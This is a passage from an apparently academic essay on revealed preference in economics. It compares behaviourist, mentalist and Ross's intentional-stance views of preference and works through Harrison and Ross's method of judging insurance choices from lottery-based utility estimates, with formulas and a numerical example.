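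She compares this with watching a child swap one picture card for another. If we ask why and the child answers "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card completes a set, helps in a game or is just prettier.

Behaviourism also lets economists apply one theory to very different choosers. People choose by impulse, by habit and after long thought, and researchers have fitted the same models to rats and pigeons. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the theory covers every consistent chooser. A mentalist may ask how anyone could choose consistently without weighing everything up. Thoma, following the economist Ken Binmore, answers that inconsistent choosers do worse, so people may have learned or evolved habits that keep them consistent.

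Critics also object that a pattern in choices can't explain choices. If preferring falafel is just choosing falafel, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means only that she chose it because she chose it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replies in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* that such preferences can explain behaviour causally. They explain it well when many different inner processes could produce the same behaviour, when we can't separate a person's own preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, or when the environment is a significant cause.

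Suppose the price of coffee rises and sales fall. Some households have worked out what they can afford, others grab whatever is on offer, and a few have quarrelled about it. The higher price caused the fall, and we can predict the size of the fall from the pattern that links purchases to prices. Knowing how each household decided would hardly improve the explanation.

### Preferences as states of mind

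Hausman has long been one of the main critics of revealed preference. He holds that preferences, as economists use the word, are total subjective comparative evaluations. An evaluation is total if it includes everything that affects the person's choice apart from her beliefs and constraints, such as how much money she has. Hausman says that even a total evaluation may rest on a whim, and that the person may abandon it when she thinks again.

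He is describing what economists are committed to, not how people think. Economists assume that a person's preferences and beliefs together determine what she chooses from her options. That assumption would fail if something else, such as a moral commitment, could affect the choice. So economists have to count moral commitments among the things that shape her preferences.

Hausman's main argument against behaviourism is that the preferences we can infer from a choice depend on the chooser's beliefs, which is also why the insurance purchases were hard to interpret. The philosopher Francesco Guala illustrates this with two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli but have opposite preferences. Vincent goes there because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly believes that it is closed.

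Thoma accepts part of this. She agrees that economists must describe options in a way that fits the person's beliefs, so Tony chose Bella Napoli when, as far as he knew, Vesuvio wasn't available. She considers this a small concession, because it brings in what people believe but not what moves them. Hausman thinks it is a bigger concession for the behaviourist, because Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and nobody watching them sit down to eat can tell which choice each has made. To find out what Tony believes, we would also have to rely on what he wants.

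Like someone holding a raffle ticket, a voter prefers an outcome that she can't choose, because she chooses only where to put her cross. Her past votes help predict how she will vote between two new candidates only because they are evidence of the policies and personalities she favours. Game theorists likewise have to assign each player a utility for every outcome, including outcomes that only the other player can bring about.

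A behaviourist can answer that preferences are patterns in what people would choose as well as in what they do choose. Hausman gives the example of a choice he has never had to make, between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. He argues that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice. Anyone who says he would take the toast if he believed both were available is attributing to him a current disposition that depends on his beliefs, which in his view is already a mentalist preference.

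Hausman agrees with Thoma that ordinary preferences aren't detailed. Whether someone wants one scoop of ice cream or two depends on what they had for dinner, whether they are on a diet and whether the second scoop will drip on their suit. Economists assume that preferences don't vary with such circumstances, which Hausman treats as an idealisation that does no harm when the omitted details make no difference. But he points out that people's choices are no more detailed than their preferences. An economist who had watched Thoma's breakfasts for months could still be surprised when she drank tea for a sore throat. This seems a good reply, since the extra detail comes from the economist's model on either view.

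Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons because economists' best theories of choice refer to beliefs and preferences as real, just as physicists' best theories do with electrons. On this view, behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Dietrich and List also reject the opposite extreme, that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states.

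Dietrich and List are functionalists about preference. They take a preference to be whatever combines with beliefs to produce choices in the right way, regardless of what it is made of. Their mentalism is therefore less demanding than the view that people consciously form a judgement before each choice.

Guala's position is somewhere between mentalism and behaviourism. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when dropped. Vincent's preference is his tendency to go to Bella Napoli when he believes that both restaurants are open. Something must underlie such a tendency and cause the behaviour, but it could be a committee's voting procedure, an animal's nervous system or a robot's program rather than a human mind. Hausman has accepted this point and now limits his account to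 human preferences.

### Beck's answers to the defenders

The philosopher Lukas Beck has replied in detail to the recent defences of revealed preference, arguing that functionalism has the same advantages that Thoma claims for behaviourism. If a preference is whatever plays a certain role, economists can apply their models to both hasty and careful choosers without knowing how either makes decisions.

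Thoma argued that functionalism fails because simple desires, not detailed rankings, explain behaviour in everyday life. Beck replies that economic theory, rather than everyday explanation, can define the role that preferences play. On this view, Thoma's preference is the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, including parts she isn't aware of. Thoma doubts that this explains anything, since it amounts to saying that something in her made her choose coffee.

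Beck concedes that this is a poor explanation of what she does on one morning, but economists seldom try to explain single choices. Suppose an economist has watched her only on days without meetings and gives coffee a higher utility than tea on all days. This summarises her choices so far accurately, but it is false as a claim about what produces them, because it rules out a mechanism that makes her switch before meetings. A mentalist who attributes a set of preferences to her is therefore claiming that she has a certain kind of mechanism, which helps to explain a large set of choices. The example works well against anyone who thinks preferences summarise actual choices, but less well against behaviourists who include hypothetical choices, since they would also say that the economist was wrong about the meeting days.

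Beck also disputes Thoma's claim that she can describe options without mentioning motives. Thoma includes a feature in the description if the person's choice would depend on whether they believed the feature was present. Thoma may believe both that coffee will make her nervous and that the kitchen clock is white, but only the first belongs in the description. Beck thinks the natural explanation is that she cares about her nerves and not about the clock, in which case the method relies on information about her motives without calling it that. A behaviourist could perhaps discover by trial and error which features matter, but would still be unable to explain why they matter.

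To test whether preferences are choices, Beck considers what would happen if we changed a choice and nothing else. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea. Under expected utility theory, she should also prefer a coin toss that gives her coffee or nothing to one that gives her tea or nothing. Now suppose someone jogs her arm, so that she picks up the tea. If her preference were just her choice, she would now prefer tea, and she should want the coin toss for tea as well. But she would still want the one for coffee, because the jog didn't change whatever underlies both choices. Beck's own example is the lemonade seller in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, who keeps reaching for his hat and ending up with a different one.

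A behaviourist might reply that she never thought one choice caused the other. She thinks that people's circumstances cause their choices, and that a preference describes which choices go with which circumstances. Beck answers with another of Guala's examples. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry there won't be a fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did.

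We can infer from Tony's regret, before we ever see him give, that he would probably give if he expected others to. Behaviourists can count Tony's expectations among his circumstances, but this brings back the psychology they wanted to leave out. Beck adds that they have no simple explanation of why his regret is evidence. This seems a weakness in any view on which only choices count, but someone can take regret into account without thinking that a preference is an inner state.

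### Ross's account

Ross takes that position, which he presented at length in his 2005 book *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science*. Maurice Lagueux's review, *Are we witnessing a revolution in methodology of economics?* (2008), considered whether it might transform how economists understand their methods. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference* (2025), Ross argues that the best defence of mainstream microeconomics appeals to Dennett's intentional stance. He also thinks philosophers can learn how the stance works by watching economists use it. On his account, economists attribute preferences to people to make sense of a whole series of actions.

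Ross keeps Samuelson's idea that economists learn about preferences from what people do, but he allows that a single choice can be a mistake. Suppose the shopper's receipts for 50 weeks fit a ranking of basket A above basket B, except that one week she paid $19 for B when A cost $16. She has broken the weak axiom, and no ranking fits all her purchases. The axiom gives us no reason to treat that week's purchase as the mistake. But an observer who takes the intentional stance also considers that she complains when the coffee runs out and that she was shopping with a crying child that week. The best interpretation is that she prefers A and picked up the wrong things.

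Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, say that economists need to abandon naive notions of revealed preference. Otherwise economists could not say that anyone had bought a bad insurance policy.

Unlike mentalists, Ross doesn't think that a preference is an inner cause of behaviour. In his 2022 paper, he describes minds as structures that people build together by interpreting one another. We attribute beliefs and wants to others and ourselves, and expect each other to live up to them. Children learn to do this with their parents' encouragement. Doing so helps us plan together, divide up work and regulate competition. On this view, a man who tells his friends that he is careful with money is partly describing himself and partly giving them a standard to hold him to.

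Ross's view of behaviourism suggests how he can answer an objection that behaviourists also faced, that preferences can't explain choices. He thinks behaviourism is essentially a method, suited to the hypothesis that most variation in behaviour comes from people's environments and not from inside them. If that is true of the shopper, then changes in prices cause most of the changes in what she buys, and her preferences describe how she responds to those changes in prices. The word "preference" doesn't refer to whatever in her nervous system moves her hand.

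This answer resembles Vredenburgh's and brings Ross quite close to the functionalists, who also say that economists can attribute preferences without knowing how the brain works. But a functionalist thinks the shopper has a preference only if some state or mechanism in her plays the role of a preference. Suppose she chose coffee for a different reason each week, and sometimes only because of where the shop had put it. A functionalist would have to identify her preference with some more complicated state, or conclude that she didn't have one. Ross could keep attributing the preference as long as it made the best sense of what she did.

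Ross does not need the agents in economic models to be like people. In *The Economic Agent: Not Human, But Important*, Ross (2012) discusses critics of mainstream economics who emphasise the differences between the two, and accepts in the subtitle that there are such differences. If preferences are attributions, an economist can attribute them to a firm or an animal on the same terms as to a person.

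The intentional stance may also help with cases like Tony's, where people's actions depend on what they expect of others. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, consider two reasons why an unpopular norm may persist. People may conceal their real preferences in public, or each may wrongly think the others support the norm. Two well-known theories, by Timur Kuran and Cristina Bicchieri, use beliefs and preferences to explain how norms change. Ross and Wang argue that economists can reconcile these theories by treating beliefs and preferences as attributed from the intentional stance. So Ross's account, unlike strict behaviourism, allows economists to include expectations in their explanations.

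### Whether most philosophers agree

In *Two philosophical blind spots in the pedagogy of undergraduate economics*, Ross (2025) says that this understanding of preferences is becoming the majority view in the philosophy of cognitive science. He wants economists to teach it when they introduce utility functions, because he thinks students would then find revealed preference easier to grasp. He also wants them to stop talking in the classroom about general rationality, which he thinks adds nothing to the idea of an agent.

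The best available figures don't support his claim about the majority. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from 2020, record the views of 1,785 philosophers. When asked what makes a mental state be about something, only 15 per cent of the 717 who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that interpretation does, while 35 per cent favoured causes or biological functions. On attitudes such as belief and desire, 46 per cent of the 794 who answered favoured the view that they are representations and 31 per cent the view that they are dispositions.

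On a third question, 58 per cent favoured externalism about mental content. This is a different thesis from Ross's, so the result doesn't show that they agree with him. Someone can hold both that a belief is a brain state and that its content depends on the person's surroundings, just as a photograph is a piece of paper but who it shows depends on who sat for it.

The survey doesn't refute Ross either. The results are for philosophers of all kinds, and specialists in cognitive science may think differently. He also says that the view is becoming the majority one, which a single survey can't test. But in his 2022 paper he supports a similar claim by listing philosophers who follow Dennett, which shows that the view has many defenders, not that most of the field holds it. He also says there that the older view of the mind as a computational process in the brain has "largely collapsed", which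 is hard to reconcile with the popularity of representations in the survey. It seems safer to call attribution a respectable minority view, at least among philosophers in general.

### Hands and Ross on Robbins and Samuelson

Hands has a different, historical complaint. In his 2005 book, Ross called the reasoning behind his view of microeconomics the "Robbins–Samuelson argument pattern". Lionel Robbins, a British economist, defined economics in the 1930s as the study of how people use scarce means that could serve different ends. He thought we know that people rank their ends partly from everyday experience and introspection. Samuelson wanted economists to stop relying on such sources, so it is odd to credit the two men with the same argument.

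Hands criticised the pairing in *Introspection, Revealed Preference, and Neoclassical Economics* (2008). By Ross's account, Hands thought it gratuitous and historically misleading to associate Ross's view with either Robbins or Samuelson. Ross answered in *Reply to Hands* that he openly criticises both men in the book. He thought the objection about Robbins worked only if the one honest way to link two historical ideas was to say they were identical, an assumption he called absurd. In *Rejoinder to Ross* (2009), Hands commented on how Ross had connected Robbins's theory of individual choice with ordinal utility theory.

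Ross is right that a philosopher can borrow from two people who disagreed. But the name "the Robbins–Samuelson argument pattern" suggests that Robbins and Samuelson shared an argument, and they disagreed widely about what economists can know about preferences. Hands seems to be right about the history, but little else depends on it, since Ross's account could be true even if nobody had held it before Dennett.

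In 2013 Hands asked whether economists could use newer versions of revealed preference theory to determine what is good for people. He recognised that these versions belonged to a broader philosophy of economics, which Ross calls Neo-Samuelsonian, and he described that philosophy as an obvious issue that people were avoiding. Ross replied in *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2021), which reconsiders how economists should judge people's welfare.

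The answer to Hands's later question depends largely on whether an account of preference allows for mistaken choices. The table compares the accounts on whether choices can be mistaken, what causes them, and where preferences are.

| Account | How a choice can be a mistake | What causes the choice | Where the preference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in choices (Samuelson, Gul and Pesendorfer, Thoma) | It can break a pattern, but nothing marks it as an error | The theory leaves this open | In what the person does or would choose |
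| States of mind (Hausman, Dietrich and List) | The person has a false belief about the options | The preference, together with beliefs | In the person's mind |
| Attribution (Ross) | It conflicts with the preferences that make the best sense of everything else the person does | Largely the person's circumstances, but no inner state that is the preference | In the pattern of the person's behaviour and circumstances, not inside the person |

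## Estimating a person's preferences from choices and judging other choices by the estimate

An economist who calls an insurance purchase a mistake needs evidence of the buyer's preferences that doesn't come from the purchase itself. Harrison and Ross propose getting it from a separate set of choices. The economist estimates which preferences best fit those choices, works out what someone with those preferences should do about the insurance, and compares this with what the person did. They call this method the quantitative intentional stance. Like the economist, Dennett's observer attributes preferences to someone and asks what it would make sense for them to do, but the economist also measures in money how good or bad the choice was for them.

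### From lotteries to insurance

*Evaluating the expected welfare gain from insurance* reported an early application, an experiment whose data Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020) later reanalysed in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*. Each of the 111 participants chose 80 times between two lotteries with stated prizes and chances, for real money. Each also made 24 decisions about whether to insure a sum of money against a possible loss. The policy covered the whole loss. The sum and the chance of losing part of it stayed the same, while the premium varied and the possible loss was one of two sizes.

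The experimenters told participants the chance of a loss, so there was less reason than with the household data to wonder whether people bought insurance because they liked the cover or because they overestimated the risk. The insurance decisions were also lottery choices, since participants were choosing between a certain sum, if they bought full cover, and a gamble, if they didn't.

The economist uses the 80 lottery choices to estimate a few numbers that describe each person's attitude to risk. From these she calculates how much buying or not buying each policy is worth to that person. She counts the difference as a welfare gain if the person takes the option worth more, or as a welfare loss if they take the other.

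### The formulas

The calculation starts with the utility of money. A common formula is

U(x) = x<sup>1−r</sup> / (1 − r)

where x is the amount the person ends up with and r describes how quickly extra money loses its importance to them. If r is 0, every dollar matters equally. If r is 0.5, the step from $5 to $6 matters about twice as much as the step from $20 to $21. (When r is exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use the logarithm of x.)

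Suppose a gamble has outcomes x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>K</sub> with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>K</sub>. Its expected utility is

EU = p<sub>1</sub>U(x<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>U(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + p<sub>K</sub>U(x<sub>K</sub>)

Utilities are hard to interpret, so the economist converts this number back into money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the person values exactly as much as the gamble. Setting U(CE) equal to EU and solving gives

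CE = [(1 − r) × EU]<sup>1/(1−r)</sup>

On this model, people avoid gambles only because of how they value money. The other main model, rank-dependent utility, also allows them to be pessimistic or optimistic about the odds. The Australian economist John Quiggin proposed it in 1982. The economist lists the outcomes from best to worst and replaces the probabilities with decision weights:

π<sub>1</sub> = ω(p<sub>1</sub>)

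π<sub>2</sub> = ω(p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>) − ω(p<sub>1</sub>)

and so on down the list, where ω is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. The value of the gamble is then

RDU = π<sub>1</sub>U(x<sub>1</sub>) + π<sub>2</sub>U(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + π<sub>K</sub>U(x<sub>K</sub>)

and its certainty equivalent comes from the same formula as before, with RDU in place of EU.

The function ω applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, which is why the outcomes have to be in order. This guarantees that the weights add up to 1. Gao and colleagues use a flexible version from the economist Drazen Prelec:

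ω(p) = exp(−η(−ln p)<sup>φ</sup>)

If η and φ are both 1, then ω(p) = p and the model reduces to expected utility. If only φ is 1, then ω(p) = p<sup>η</sup>. A person with η above 1 gives good outcomes less weight than their probability, and is in that sense a pessimist.

Harrison and Ross say that the weighting of probabilities may be "virtual" in Dennett's sense, so that the formula describes how a person's choices vary with their circumstances, whatever process produces those choices. They don't claim that anyone performs the calculations in their head.

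### One policy, two answers

Suppose a woman has $20 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $15 of it. She pays $2.40 to insure against the whole loss. The policy costs more than the average loss of $1.50, but she may dislike risk enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose also that her lottery choices give an estimated r of 0.5.

With this r, the utility of $20 is 8.94 and the utility of $5 is 4.47. If she goes uninsured, her expected utility is 0.9 × 8.94 + 0.1 × 4.47, or about 8.50. The certainty equivalent is (0.5 × 8.50)<sup>2</sup>, or $18.05 if the expected utility is not rounded first. So she should pay at most $1.95 to remove the risk. Paying $2.40 leaves her with $17.60 for certain, which is 45 cents less than the certainty equivalent of staying uninsured.

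Now suppose she is also a pessimist, with ω(p) = p<sup>1.5</sup>. The better outcome, keeping her $20, has a probability of 0.9 but gets a weight of 0.9<sup>1.5</sup>, or 0.854. The bad outcome gets the remaining 0.146. The gamble is worth only $17.18 to her, so she should pay up to $2.82 for the policy, and buying it for $2.40 leaves her 42 cents better off.

| | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
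|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping $20 | 0.900 | 0.854 |
| Weight on being left with $5 | 0.100 | 0.146 |
| Certainty equivalent if uninsured | $18.05 | $17.18 |
| Most she should pay for cover | $1.95 | $2.82 |
| Sure sum if she insures for $2.40 | $17.60 | $17.60 |
| Effect of buying on her welfare | 45 cents worse off | 42 cents better off |

She has done the same thing in both cases, at the same price and with the same attitude to money. Whether she made a mistake depends on whether the economist attributes pessimism to her.

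The judgement also depends on r. If r were 0.9, she should pay up to $2.44 even under expected utility, and the purchase would be a very slight gain. If r were about 1.14, expected utility would give the same limit of $2.82 as the pessimistic model. Choices at different odds can distinguish these two models, as with the insured households. If the chance of losing the $15 were 50 per cent, the limit would be $10.84 under the pessimistic model and $10.34 under expected utility with the higher r.

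Even then, hardly anyone's choices fit a formula perfectly. The economist therefore assumes that people usually choose the option worth more to them but sometimes slip, and that they slip more often when the options are close. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−D/μ</sup>)

where D is the value of A minus the value of B, on a scale that runs from 0 for the worst prize in the pair to 1 for the best, and μ measures how erratic the person is. If our buyer follows expected utility with an r of 0.5 and a μ of 0.1, she will buy the $2.40 policy about 44 per cent of the time, although she shouldn't. At a premium of $4, which would leave her $2.05 worse off, she will still buy it about a quarter of the time.

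To fit the model, the economist can look for the values of r, η, φ and μ that make the person's 80 choices most probable. The method allows for mistakes in the lottery choices, but assumes they were random enough to leave a detectable pattern. This is close to Dennett's idea of a real pattern in noisy data.

### What the experiments found

Harrison and Ng criticise the many field trials of insurance in poor countries that measure success by how many people buy the policy. In their own experiment, they found striking evidence that people lost out by buying policies they should have refused or refusing policies they should have bought.

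For nine of the 111 participants, the computer couldn't find a best set of estimates under any model. For another 22, it found one with a simpler model but not with the most general rank-dependent model. An economist who drops such people, or uses a simpler model for them just because it works, may get a misleading picture of the group.

Gao and colleagues dealt with this by estimating everyone's preferences together. Their method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values and narrows the range as evidence comes in. It estimates from all the participants' choices which preferences are common in their population, and uses this as the starting point for each individual. A person's estimate depends mostly on their own choices if those show a clear pattern, and is closer to the average if they show little. This gave estimates for all 111 people.

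Most of the new estimates were close to the old ones, but some differed in ways that mattered. For six people, the old estimates implied that extra money became more important to them the more they had, and the new ones implied the reverse. For three people, the change went the other way. One participant's old estimates combined an unusual taste for large sums with extreme pessimism, and the two largely cancelled out. The new estimates for that participant showed mild, ordinary risk aversion and modest pessimism. Across the group, estimated welfare losses of more than $5 on a single decision almost disappeared, while losses of up to $1 and gains of up to $4 became more common.

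So whether a person made a mistake can now depend partly on what other people chose. This seems a reasonable way to handle weak evidence. Doctors consider how common a disease is when they interpret a doubtful test result, and Dennett's observer assumes that a stranger wants what people generally want. But this approach tends to make unusual people look more ordinary than they are. This would happen to the spider collector if he had made only a few choices and the economist knew mainly about people who dislike spiders.

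Treating a group as if it were one person also has risks. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, give an example in which a third of the people overweight the worst outcomes, a third overweight the best and a third do neither. An economist who combined all their choices and fitted a single weighting function could conclude that people typically overweight both extremes, although nobody in the group does. Gao and colleagues avoid this by letting each person's preferences differ from the average.

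When the estimate of a person's preferences also draws on information from the group, each person needs to answer fewer questions. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis using a random 20 of each person's 80 lottery choices. They again estimated how well each person had done on the insurance decisions, as a share of the best they could have done. The correlation between these estimates and those based on all 80 choices was 0.79, rising to 0.90 with 40 choices and 0.97 with 60. A shorter test therefore gives much the same answer as a longer one, but this agreement doesn't establish that the longer test is accurate.

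Gao and colleagues also considered withdrawing the insurance halfway through from anyone whose estimated losses so far exceeded their gains. They calculated that this would have raised the group's total welfare by 108 per cent. One participant lost on most of the decisions and, by this standard, would have been better off without the offer. Another was about as likely to lose as to gain on each decision, but the gains were larger, so withdrawing the offer would have been a bad idea. However, the economists use the same estimates to decide who is losing and to measure the benefit of withdrawing the offer. If the estimates are wrong about someone, they may take away a product that suited that person and count the person as better off.

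### Monroe's warning about types

Harrison and Ng initially sorted people into two types by testing whether each person's lottery choices showed statistically significant signs of probability weighting. They judged the insurance decisions of people who showed such signs by rank-dependent utility, and everyone else's by expected utility. The economist Brian Monroe has argued that this method is unsafe, and Harrison and Ross, who edited the volume containing Monroe's chapter, accept his argument.

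A test may find no significant effect even when there is one. A person may weight probabilities heavily but choose so erratically that 80 choices don't reveal it. If the economist then applies expected utility, she sets η and φ to exactly 1, though she knows only that she can't rule out 1. In the invented case, an economist who failed to detect a person's pessimism would tell that person the $2.40 policy had made them worse off.

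Monroe's simulations showed that sorting people in this way can change the results considerably, though it affects the size of the estimated gain or loss more than its sign. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by using the rank-dependent model for everybody. Expected utility is a special case of that model, so people who don't weight probabilities will get values of η and φ near 1.

Harrison and Ross allow an exception when a policymaker has an explicit reason to judge everyone by expected utility, even people whom the other model describes better. She is then deciding which preferences deserve respect, and she cannot settle that with lottery data, however much she has.

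### From one task to another, and from one year to the next

Harrison and Ross say that anyone who wants to allow that some choices are mistakes has to assume that a person's attitudes to risk carry over, to some extent, from one setting to another. If a person could have different preferences in every setting, no choice in one setting could conflict with a choice in another.

In Harrison and Ng's experiment, the assumption was about as safe as it could be. The lotteries and insurance both involved small sums of money and known odds, and they differed mainly in the use of the word "insurance". Even that word may matter, because some people may value being insured in itself or feel that prudent people buy cover. An economist who judges their insurance choices by their lottery choices will count this as an error. The experiment on index insurance raised the same worry.

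The gap between the choices used to estimate preferences and the choices being judged is wider outside the laboratory. Gao and colleagues imagine a researcher planning a trial of health insurance for potentially fatal illnesses in rural Ethiopia. They think it would be unethical for her to go ahead if she knew only how American students choose between money lotteries. Money lotteries with Ethiopians would be better evidence. Choices about real but non-fatal health risks would be better still, though the money lotteries would still have some value. They recommend combining all this evidence, weighted by how relevant it seems, and say that nobody knows whether the task and the model are the right ones.

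An estimate of someone's preferences today also has to be a guide to their preferences later, because a pension or an insurance policy may run for decades. Harrison and Ross note that economists mean different things by stable preferences. A population's average preferences may stay the same while its members' change, or individuals' preferences may change in ways that follow from changes in their lives. Someone who becomes more cautious after having a child doesn't have stable preferences in the strictest sense, but an economist who knows about the child can allow for the change. Harrison and Ross say the method needs only this kind of predictability.

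Morten Lau, Hong Il Yoo and Hongming Zhao examined whether people's preferences are stable over time, using data from laboratory experiments that had tested the same people more than once. Preferences appeared stable under expected utility theory but not under cumulative prospect theory, whichever definition of stability the researchers used. Prospect theory adds a special dislike of losses, so that someone given $60 who then stands to lose $20 thinks about losing $20, not about having $40 left. In this theory, three things can make people avoid risk: the declining importance of extra money, pessimism and the dislike of losses. None of them stayed the same over time.

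This result gives expected utility only limited support, because a model with only r and some noise to estimate has fewer ways to change than one with several parameters that can substitute for each other. When the more detailed model's estimates are unstable, we can't easily tell whether people's preferences changed or the data were insufficient to estimate its parameters precisely. Rank-dependent utility could have the same problem, since r can rise while pessimism falls, leaving most choices unchanged.

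Harrison and Ross no longer use prospect theory, but for a different reason. When Harrison and J. Todd Swarthout tested several models on hundreds of people, rank-dependent utility fitted more of them than any other model, and expected utility came second. Prospect theory did poorly because people mostly did think about the $40.

A person whose choices look consistent on one occasion may also not look consistent on the next. Nitsch (2022) found that measures of how economically rational an individual's choices are have low reliability, and confirmed this in eight data sets with more than 1,600 participants in total. This isn't direct evidence about attitudes to risk, but it is a reason not to rely on a single laboratory session when judging what someone does for years afterwards.

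### Why blame the insurance choice?

If a woman's preferences are stable and her lottery choices conflict with her insurance choices, at least one set of choices must fail to match her preferences. The economist blames the insurance choices. But the economist could instead have estimated the woman's preferences from her 24 insurance decisions and concluded that the woman was bad at choosing lotteries.

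Harrison and Ross face the same question in a study for a South African investment company, where they used lotteries to judge people's choices of funds. They trust the lotteries because choices between simple gambles, made under controlled conditions, arguably show attitudes to risk more directly and with less noise. That seems right for funds, whose returns are hard to understand. It is less obvious for insurance, because most adults have bought insurance but few have ever been asked to make 80 choices between pairs of gambles.

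The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel use a more cautious rule, which *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) describes. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. Suppose someone buys a policy when the form calls it insurance and refuses it when the form calls it a lottery. Bernheim and Rangel draw no conclusion about which is better for her, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable misunderstanding of the options. This avoids treating either choice as a mistake without a reason, but it leaves an adviser with little to say in exactly the cases where people need advice. The quantitative intentional stance gives an answer in those cases because it uses a model to estimate the person's preferences when her choices conflict.

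Choosing a model also involves judging which departures from expected utility are mistakes. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, discusses a method by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues, intended mainly for professionals such as doctors who act for clients. They fit prospect theory to a client's hypothetical choices, because they think it describes people accurately, and then work out the expected utility preferences behind those choices, because they think people ought to maximise expected utility. On this method, the pessimism of the woman with the $2.40 policy is a distortion to be removed, and she should have kept her money. Harrison and Ross would normally treat her pessimism as part of what she prefers, and conclude that she spent the money well.

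Both answers are reasonable. If she would be embarrassed to learn that she had treated a 10 per cent chance like a 14.6 per cent one, we should probably correct for it. If she says that she knows the odds perfectly well but wants to give more thought to the worst case, an economist seems to have no right to overrule her. Someone would have to ask her, and her answer could affect whether we should make the correction even if all her lottery choices stayed the same.

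### A rational agent inside the person

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more general objection in 2016. They were criticising preference purification, in which economists try to recover the preferences people would have if they didn't make errors of reasoning. They argued that this makes sense only if each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, which a faulty psychological shell distorts. Psychologists have no evidence of such an agent, so there may be no undistorted preferences to recover.

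An experiment that Beck cites illustrates the worry. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose between an apple and a chocolate bar to receive a week later. Their choices depended on whether the researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon. Judging that the time of asking shouldn't matter doesn't settle whether a worker who answers differently at different times really prefers the apple or the chocolate. There may be no answer unless some part of her had a fixed preference all along.

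Hausman replied that we can often tell, without assuming an inner agent, what someone would prefer if she were rational. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, goes on them anyway and regrets them immediately afterwards. If she picks cake over fruit, we can reasonably infer from what else we know about her that she would choose the fruit if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered with counterexamples and insisted that even this story relies on an inner agent.

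Beck thinks the two sides have different ideas of rationality. If being rational means forming preferences by correct reasoning, then something in the person must do that reasoning, and the objection has force. But rationality can also mean that a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose an eccentric billionaire offers you an enormous sum to believe p, that if p then q, and that q is false. You may have excellent reasons to accept, but your beliefs would still be inconsistent. In this second sense of rationality, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together, and nobody needs to find them inside her.

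Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma. If the corrected preferences are real attitudes, we have no evidence that people have them. If they are only hypothetical, it is unclear why satisfying them should benefit the actual person. He answers that economists can specify how informed and consistent preferences need to be without saying anything about how the mind produces them. He also argues, with the stamp collector as an example, that people tend to serve their own goals better when they act on well-informed and consistent preferences.

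The quantitative intentional stance seems to avoid half of this dilemma. The estimate of r summarises what someone does across many choices, slips included, and the method doesn't require a calculating agent behind them. Ross has particularly little reason to believe in such an agent, since he denies that preferences are inside people. But if a woman buys a policy and an economist uses a formula fitted to her other choices to tell her that she shouldn't have, the economist's authority to judge her purchase still needs defending. Harrison and Ross's best answer is that the formula comes from her own conduct. Her purchase conflicts with her other choices, and the economist sides with those because they are the larger and clearer part of the evidence.

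Consistency doesn't settle every such case. Both models in the insurance example give a complete and transitive ranking, and no dealer could exploit a buyer who fits either model the way the dealer exploited the stamp collector. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether rationality also requires people to weight outcomes by their true probabilities. So an economist who accepts Beck's or Fumagalli's reply still has to decide whether the buyer's limit was $1.95 or $2.82.

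Sugden concluded that economists should stop trying to measure welfare in this way and should aim instead to give people more opportunities to choose. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) calls Sugden's criticism of earlier methods powerful but doesn't think it justifies so radical a change. If economists made that change, they could tell the participant who lost on nearly every insurance decision little more than that she had been free to refuse.

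### Welfare and well-being

Hands asks whether revealed preference theory can show what is good for people. This is a different question from the one about inner agents, though the two are easy to confuse, because it would remain even if everyone chose consistently. The policy may help the woman sleep better, and she may also have spent money on it that she needed for something else. The calculation leaves out both effects, because it includes only the sums she might end up with and how she weighs them.

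Ross answers in *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* that economists should claim less. He thinks their subject is welfare in the technical sense, which they have good tools for measuring, rather than well-being, about which philosophers have always disagreed. He also thinks economists should leave judging how rational people are in general to philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle. In his view, economics is meant to guide public and corporate policy, not private lives.

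This reply works well for an insurance regulator. If most buyers of a policy lose by the standard of their own attitudes to risk, she has good reason to look into how firms sell it, even if a few buyers have peace of mind. The reply works less well when the economist's results reach individuals. People who hear that a purchase reduced their welfare will think they are worse off and expect this to matter to them. If welfare is a technical measure that leaves out some of what they care about, a loss of welfare is only one consideration, and sometimes a weak one. Harrison and Ross accept that the weight such findings deserve depends heavily on the circumstances.

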